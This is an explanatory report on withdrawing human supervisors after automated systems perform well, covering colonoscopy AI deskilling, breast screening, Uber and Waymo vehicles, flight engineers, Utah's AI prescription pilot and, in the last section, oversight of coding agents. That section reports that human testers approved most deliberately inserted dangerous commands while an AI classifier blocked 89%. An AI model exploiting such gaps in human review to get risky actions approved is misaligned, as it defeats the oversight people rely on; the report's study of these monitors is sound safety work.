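A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the unaided doctors in every trial had lost six points, the real gain would be only about two. That assumption is extreme, since doctors who are new to AI when a trial begins have had little time to change. A trial could also understate the benefit if doctors learn from the AI and carry the lesson over to unaided work, because the comparison group would then improve. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over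 Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials for this general problem.

One solution is to compare doctors who have the AI with different doctors who have never had it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study that did roughly this, using more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals. The study compared 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected sites that received an AI tool with 547 doctors at 97 control sites. Detection improved with AI at every skill level. A loss of skill among the control doctors can't easily explain this improvement, because they worked at other hospitals. So AI probably helps doctors find more adenomas, although earlier trials may still have overstated the benefit.

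Finding more adenomas may not prevent much more cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that many of the extra growths are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### A larger trial in Norway

The closest thing to a replication is a trial at three Norwegian clinics, with Mori again among the researchers. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

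| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, three did better after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, and three did worse. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They seemed to keep some of that gain after the AI was removed, but the part they kept almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors.

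This doesn't rule out a modest loss. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, and the Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true loss of two to five points would fit both studies.

The outcome measure could also have missed a loss of skill, because it excluded polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas stayed stable, which suggests that any loss there involved small growths. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase than in the first, which should have improved their work and could have masked some harm from AI. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, and if they had paid little attention to it, they would have had little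 reason to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations on days in between those when they used AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool altogether. The harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, but most hospitals that buy it intend to keep it.

### Can doctors learn from the AI?

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence that clinicians can lose skill when they use AI routinely. The researchers installed AI in half the examination rooms at one centre and tracked results from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. For each group of doctors, they kept a running total of how far results were above or below the expected level.

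Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved at unaided examinations, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the doctors were not beginners. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study was concentrated among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

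Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the same Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group examined without AI, and Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, doctors could perform worse while the AI is on even though they have lost no skill.

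In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers note that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, large enough for doctors to see without help, so the researchers think unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. That is plausible, but the reply's cancer rates are puzzling. It gives them as 1.8% and 0.7%, whereas 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%.

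### Lost skill or less effort?

A doctor who does worse without AI may have lost skill or may just be trying less hard. The Polish study can't distinguish between the two, even though its title refers to deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which mostly describes reduced effort.

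There are other reasons to suspect reduced effort. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors also kept practising, doing 648 of the study's diagnostic examinations without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. The Norwegian doctors, who could no longer count on AI at all, performed about as well as before.

Expecting help may by itself make people try less hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors in the AI group did worse than unaided doctors even before they saw the AI's suggestion.

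The Polish doctors' results on days with AI are evidence that they did not merely relax on days without it. If they had, they should have done at least as well with AI as they did before it was introduced. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, compared with 28.4% before, though this difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill could explain the lower rate, because a doctor using AI still has to bring each part of the bowel into view and spot what the software misses, but a change in patients or a heavier workload could also explain it.

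AI may also change how doctors search for growths. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for the software to mark something. If doctors took that habit into unaided examinations, they could miss growths even while trying as hard as ever. Levartovsky and Kopylov expect this to matter most for sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that AI detects less well. The Polish detection rate excluded these lesions, so the study could have underestimated the harm.

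Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, prefer the term "skill reallocation" and compare it with the use of calculators and autopilots. Doctors who leave some of the searching to AI might give more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about each growth. That hope is reasonable, but if the Polish doctors did redirect their attention, it did not raise their detection rate with AI above the earlier unaided rate.

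Researchers could try to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by recording doctors' eye movements on days without AI. They could also test whether detection recovers immediately when doctors know that somebody will check their work. Immediate recovery would point to reduced effort, while recovery only after weeks of practice would make lost skill more likely.

### Trainees who learn with AI

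An experienced doctor who loses a skill may be able to recover it, but a trainee who always had AI may never have acquired it, a problem called never-skilling. To test for it, researchers need to compare the unaided performance of people who learned with AI and people who learned without it. The Norwegian trial didn't do this, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined.

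In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors in Poland and found that those who had trained with AI did better than those who had trained conventionally. This is evidence against never-skilling, but with only six doctors, one or two unusually able trainees could have produced the result.

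In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology trainees score the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays of Covid patients. Each trainee scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always on the screen. Errors fell as the trainees got more help, and a measure of agreement between them rose from 0.67 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the AI was wrong by more than two points on the 18-point scale, the trainees tended to resist its suggestion.

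Savardi and colleagues, however, use "deskilling" to mean following the AI when it is wrong, which is closer to automation bias. They did not test the trainees without AI after a period of using it, so the results do not show whether the trainees had learned anything. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells. The experiment measured how they responded to AI suggestions but likewise did not measure how prolonged use affected their own judgement.

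Trials of language models have often ended without testing participants again unaided. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each worked through three written cases. Those with ChatGPT made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with only conventional resources. The trial measured accuracy, confidence and speed, but had no later test without ChatGPT. Students would have scored about the same whether they had learned a lot from its explanations or simply copied its answers.

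*The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) describes a later trial in which 64 junior eye doctors worked for two weeks on a project to build software that identifies cataracts, half of them with ChatGPT. The researchers followed up after a two-week break from ChatGPT. Because the project was to build software, the trial is evidence about research skills rather than diagnosis.

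Trainees may also learn the wrong things. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes never-skilling from "mis-skilling", in which doctors adopt an AI's faults without questioning them. A test that only measures whether trainees can work alone might not detect mis-skilling if the examiners rely on the same AI to decide which answers are correct.

### Has anyone found a way to preserve skill?

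In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice without AI, either in normal work or on a simulator. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend something similar for trainees, along with formal tests of their competence. Neither letter tests the idea, but the colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence. The Polish clinics already had regular AI-off days, which covered nearly half of the later examinations. If AI did cause the fall in detection, those days were not enough to prevent it. Doctors at the Japanese centre also worked both with and without AI, and detection there did not fall. Neither study included doctors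 who used AI all the time, so detection in both places might have been worse without the unaided work.

Practising without AI on patients also means that some adenomas are missed. Suppose AI adds eight detections per hundred examinations, as the trials suggest, and a clinic does 1,000 examinations a year. If it turns the AI off for 100 of them, it will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. If the practice keeps unaided detection six points higher than it would otherwise be, the clinic makes up for those eight only after about 133 further examinations in which the AI is unexpectedly unavailable. A clinic with reliable equipment may never have that many. But if the practice also helps doctors notice what the AI misses, raising detection by just one point in the other 900 examinations would add nine detections, more than the eight lost.

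Another option is to have doctors read each image before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung scan studies, argues that this order preserves diagnostic skill because radiologists still have to interpret every scan themselves. Reading first added about 78 seconds per scan on average, while showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The argument about skill is plausible, but the review includes no measurements of radiologists' unaided skill after months of working either way. Doctors may also put less effort into their own reading once they know that help is coming.

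In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori suggest that psychological nudges might restore critical thinking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested nudges in a randomised trial with doctors who used a language model. The nudges targeted automation bias, however, and a doctor who learns to reject bad advice more often can still get worse at unaided diagnosis.

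Some skills may not be worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, but the reasoning is sound where a new technique replaces the old fallback. In the years in between, though, some patients presumably still needed open surgery from surgeons with little practice in it. But in colonoscopy, doctors are still responsible for finding what the AI misses, so they need to keep the skill of looking for themselves.

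Hospitals can check whether skill is declining by recording performance with and without AI separately, as Van de Sande and colleagues recommend, since a combined figure could stay level while unaided detection fell. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided detection from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before introducing AI and another 800 after. The Polish doctors averaged only about 42 each in the three months before AI was introduced. A hospital could pool its doctors' results, but the average might then hide one doctor's decline. Recorded examinations with known growths would be more practical, because every doctor could search the same recordings each year, and no patient would have to go without AI for the test.

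## Where else have supervisors been removed after good results?

Breast-screening programmes, airlines and robotaxi companies have all used fewer people to watch a system after it performed well, and in most of these cases safety held steady or improved. Uber reduced the number of operators in its self-driving test cars in 2017 without comparable evidence, and about five months later a car whose only operator was distracted killed a pedestrian. Utah plans to withdraw doctors from its AI prescription pilot, but they were still reviewing every renewal when the state and the company last described the pilot's progress in detail.

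| Case | What had been tested | Who was removed | What remained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | The reduced arrangement itself | Second radiologist, for most women | One radiologist, AI, and a second radiologist for high-risk images | More cancers found, no clear change in cancers between screenings |
| Uber test cars | A tablet for taking notes | Second operator | One operator doing both jobs | A death, then the return of the second operator |
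| Waymo robotaxis | Driving with safety drivers on board | Safety driver | Remote staff who advise the car | Fewer injuries than with human drivers |
| Airliners | Two-pilot jets in service | Flight engineer | Two pilots and automated systems | Lower accident rates, for several reasons |
| Utah prescriptions | Renewals that doctors also reviewed | Nobody yet | Planned: sample checks and automated monitoring | Too early to tell |

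### Breast screening

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to keep this up because they have too few experienced breast radiologists. Like Japan's care homes, these countries were under pressure to manage with fewer people whether or not AI worked.

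A Swedish trial tested using AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI rated the risk of each examination and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read high-risk ones. This cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That implies that roughly nine in ten examinations in the AI-supported group had only one reader.

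| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a good test of reduced supervision because they appear whether or not the radiologists think they did well. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. An 18% increase would mean about three more such cancers per 10,000 women.

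The rise in the share of cancers detected, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is easy to misread because, for every 10,000 women, the AI group had 14 more cancers found at screening but only about two fewer found between screenings. Both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so without AI most of the extra ones would probably have been found later, or never. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but confirming it would require longer follow-up.

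The trial also doesn't show that the second radiologist contributed nothing. The AI may have helped find enough additional cancers to outweigh those a second reader would have caught. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If it rated an examination as risky enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than two. A hospital with enough staff might therefore find more cancers by adding AI and keeping both radiologists.

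Some programmes had dropped a second reader before Gommers and colleagues published these results. In late 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark began having one radiologist read mammograms that AI rated as likely to be normal, and kept two for the others. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. In 2023, St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, where ScreenTrustCAD took place, replaced one of its two readers with AI. Both programmes still have a radiologist look at every mammogram.

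Other countries have been more cautious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied the use of AI in Germany, where the screening programme requires two independent radiologists. In England, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 past mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and found that the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to adjust its threshold for flagging a case. A hospital that had dropped its second reader based on the simulation alone would have discovered this while the system was already affecting patients' care.

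The Swedish trial is strong evidence that today's radiologists can work this way, but not that their successors can. Their successors will read far fewer mammograms, and for most of those they will have no colleague's reading to compare with their own.

### Uber's test cars

Uber reduced supervision while its driving system was still under development. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, describes how each test car used to carry two operators. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, while the other watched a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet had made note-taking easier, but that was no evidence that one person could watch the road as well as two.

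On 18 March 2018 one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Its system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The system detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over.

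The operator was looking down towards a phone that had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had recently received a reward for good performance. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is consistent with experiments in which people busy with other tasks miss the failures of a reliable system. But streaming a show also broke a clear company rule, and one crash is not enough to tell how many other operators were paying attention.

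A second operator might also have missed the pedestrian while watching a laptop. But the NTSB argues that a colleague also reminds the driver of the job, and few people would stream a show for 40 minutes next to a workmate. The lone operator also had more to do, including using the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

Uber had weakened other protections too. It had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Uber's replacement braked less hard, and only if it could prevent a crash altogether. Volvo's simulations suggest the factory system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. Each of these decisions left more to the operator, and Uber made them without properly assessing their combined risk.

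Uber could have discovered the problem with its operators sooner. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Uber switched to one operator per car in the middle of that period.

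When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators back in each car and left Volvo's braking system on. A new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. So Uber had concluded that it needed more supervision, even though it had also improved the software.

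### Robotaxis without safety drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, waited longer. It tested its cars with safety drivers for years before opening driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020, and later expanded to other cities. Remote staff can send guidance to a car that has trouble interpreting a scene, but they do not steer it or watch every car continuously.

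*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and estimates for human drivers are imperfect because people don't report every crash, but the differences are too large for these problems to explain easily.

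However, the comparison is with ordinary drivers, not with Waymo's cars when they had safety drivers. The results are good evidence that the service without safety drivers was safer than ordinary driving, but it might have been safer still with them. Death rates are also hard to judge from this many miles, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death.

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a rival owned mainly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person in the driver's seat would very probably have realised that somebody was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it said the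 company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with human drivers on board, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of that year.

Cruise could have had a good average record and still been unprepared for this crash. Safety drivers are useful partly because they can recognise a situation that nobody thought to test.

### The flight engineer

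Until the 1980s, most large airliners carried a flight engineer, who managed systems such as fuel, electrical power and hydraulics. Manufacturers designed new jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, that two pilots could fly without an engineer. The main US pilots' union objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. That July, it concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member.

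The task force had much more evidence than a short trial could provide. The DC-9 and the Boeing 737 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s, while other jets flew with three crew members. Some US airlines even put a third person in the 737 under agreements with their unions, so the same aircraft had flown with both crew sizes. Manufacturers had also studied how much work each pilot would have in the new cockpits.

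Much of the engineer's work disappeared instead of passing to the pilots. Automatic systems took over routine adjustments, and new displays alerted the pilots to faults, so nobody had to scan a wall of dials. The two remaining pilots could still check each other's work.

Fatal accidents per flight fell over the following decades, and the two-pilot jets have generally had better safety records than the three-crew jets they replaced. The newer jets also had more reliable engines, better warnings of approaching terrain and crews better trained in teamwork, so the effect of removing the engineer can't be separated from the effects of these improvements. Their record is strong evidence that removing the engineer did not cause a large increase in accidents, but the improvements could have hidden a small loss of safety.

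A third person in the cockpit did not guarantee that anybody was watching. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, including its flight engineer, were so busy with a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. The crash killed 101 people.

An extra pilot has sometimes saved lives, though. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic power, and a training captain who was travelling as a passenger worked the throttles while the regular crew did everything else. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Such emergencies are so rare that the task force could reasonably judge a third crew member unnecessary, but a workload test based on normal flights would give these emergencies too little weight.

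### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew a patient's prescription, and doctors are due to check fewer of its decisions as the pilot progresses. The signed agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, sets the threshold for this change at the first 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same threshold. Fortune (2026), however, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. State officials may have added this stricter rule later, since they can amend the plan in writing.

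The difference matters because the original list had about 190 drugs. If each of the 250 patients renewed one prescription, each drug would average 1.3 renewals. Doctors might see dozens of renewals for common blood-pressure tablets and hardly any for blood thinners, where a mistake can be more dangerous. A threshold of 250 in each category would test the rarer drugs much better.

Reaching the number does not automatically end the review. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), state officials wrote that the AI must first demonstrate "consistent safety". Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The pilot had received 2,317 requests by September. These probably came from well over 250 patients, so the state may have kept doctors in place longer than the agreement required. The agreement was for 12 months from October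 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, and it is unclear whether Utah has granted the extension.

Some of the evidence for the AI came from a task other than renewing prescriptions. Fortune repeats Doctronic's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to Utah, this figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed since the last prescription.

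The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that missing medical records matter most in the treatment of chronic disease, the pilot's focus. The AI can see which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but this record lacks test results and doctors' notes. The office considered requiring access to full records or a video consultation, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to choose one and record the reason if they refuse. It argued that a stricter rule would exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, including the 22% of Utah adults who, by one estimate, have no primary-care provider.

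The office chose the softer rule on medical records partly because doctors were reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply if the pilot reaches its second phase, when patients will receive their medicine before a doctor has reviewed the decision. Officials could easily overlook this because the rule itself would stay the same.

The memorandum also compares the AI with current practice, in which doctors often approve batches of renewals with little individual review and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill based only on their own records. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Both may be right, since a doctor who barely looks at a renewal provides little protection. To judge whether removing the doctor makes patients less safe,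 the state would need to know how many dangerous renewals ordinary practice and the AI each let through.

Officials have moved towards more supervision for some drugs. The memorandum proposes that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and then have a doctor review their case twice a year. Patients taking the steroid prednisone long term or the diuretic chlorthalidone would have similar visits. These rules would concentrate doctors' time on the patients at greatest risk. The proposals for the blood thinners and chlorthalidone also require recent laboratory results, which undermines the memorandum's argument that the drug list had already excluded the medicines for which full records matter most.

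Once doctors reviewed only a sample of renewals, another AI model would still review every conversation, pharmacists could still refer a renewal to a doctor, and patients could still ask for a doctor's review. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous combination of drugs but will usually know little about the patient's recent test results, and the second AI model may miss the same errors as the first.

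About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in a public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also summarised Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst when the AI and doctors disagreed. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Utah may therefore have to decide whether to reduce doctors' review before it knows how much patients gain from the service.

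If the AI harms somebody, it may be hard to hold the company responsible. Doctronic told Fortune that it had malpractice insurance for the AI, but its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the denial and lifting the limit for the pilot's renewals. Federal regulators may offer little protection, since Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it would not intervene.

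Utah has extended the approach to new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an acne service from Nolla Health that also has three stages of review by doctors. It is one of the pilots that Vaidya reported could eventually operate without human review. First prescriptions are harder to check than renewals because no earlier doctor has chosen the drug, so good results with renewals would be little evidence of how well AI handles first prescriptions.

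### What separated the successes from the failures

Sweden's researchers and the US task force had evidence about the smaller team before most institutions adopted it. Uber had none when it moved to single operators. Utah's plan falls in between, because in its second phase the AI would act first and a doctor would check every decision soon afterwards. That is a reasonable way to test reduced supervision, as long as the doctor can usually catch a wrong renewal before it causes harm.

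It also matters how much work is left for the people who remain. New cockpits removed much of the engineer's work, and Swedish radiologists had 44% less reading to do, but Uber's remaining operator took on a second set of duties.

Failures also have to come to light without help from the remaining supervisors. A missed breast cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and plane crashes are impossible to overlook. If a patient has a stroke after a prescription is wrongly renewed, though, people may blame the patient's illness rather than the renewal. Utah requires Doctronic to report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but the company may never hear that a patient went to hospital. Officials could partly fill this gap by comparing hospital admissions for Doctronic's patients and for similar patients who renewed their prescriptions elsewhere.

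Careful preparation does not fully explain why some removals succeed. Waymo and Cruise both tested their cars with safety drivers and had official permission to remove them, yet only one of them still runs a robotaxi service. Waymo may have had better software, and Cruise was unlucky that another driver hit a pedestrian and threw them in front of its car. Success does not depend on being able to reverse the decision either. Uber put its second operator back within months, while airlines could not have brought back flight engineers without redesigning their cockpits. The harder a removal is to reverse, the more evidence an institution needs beforehand. A screening programme that stops training enough radiologists for double reading could also find its decision hard to reverse.

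## How does human review change as AI agents improve?

As AI agents improve, people approve fewer of their individual actions and review a smaller share of their finished work, while automated checks take over much of the reviewing. Trust is part of the reason, but programmers also have more AI-written code than they have time to read. This loss of human review is easier to undo than the removal of flight engineers, since a company can often restore a human check by changing a setting. After a series of incidents in 2026, AI companies tightened their controls, but they relied more on software and restricted access than on extra human reviewers.

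Most of the evidence comes from programming. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes a task or gets stuck. Programmers can approve each action, watch and interrupt, or wait to review the finished work. That work usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can discuss before adding them to the main code. Programmers can also leave any of these checks to another AI model.

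### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to approval fatigue over time. Users who wanted fewer requests could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to set up, or turn the requests off.

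Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

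Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. The news site The Decoder was more skeptical, pointing out that these users "don't intervene much more often".

How often people interrupt an agent is weak evidence of how closely they watch it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some of these interruptions must have caught real mistakes, but others just got the job done faster.

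A user who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing one. If users refuse 3% of permission requests, which is about the current average, and each turn contains ten requests, they will refuse at least one in roughly 26% of turns, assuming refusals are independent. Someone who switches to automatic approval gives up those refusals, and a rise of four percentage points in interruptions may not make up for them.

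The two groups also differ in ways other than experience. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then. New users started with manual approval because it was the default, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

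Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This reduction looks justified, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among outside customers who build their own agents on Claude, however, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

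The agent also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but it most needs a supervisor when it is confidently wrong.

The form of oversight has changed, but these figures can't show whether there is less of it. Finding out would require comparing how many harmful actions people stop under each arrangement.

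### Can people spot a dangerous command?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that the company reported earlier in the year. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that many were harmless, so the company tested whether people catch dangerous requests. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

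| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the laboratory experiments on complacency.

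In this test, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

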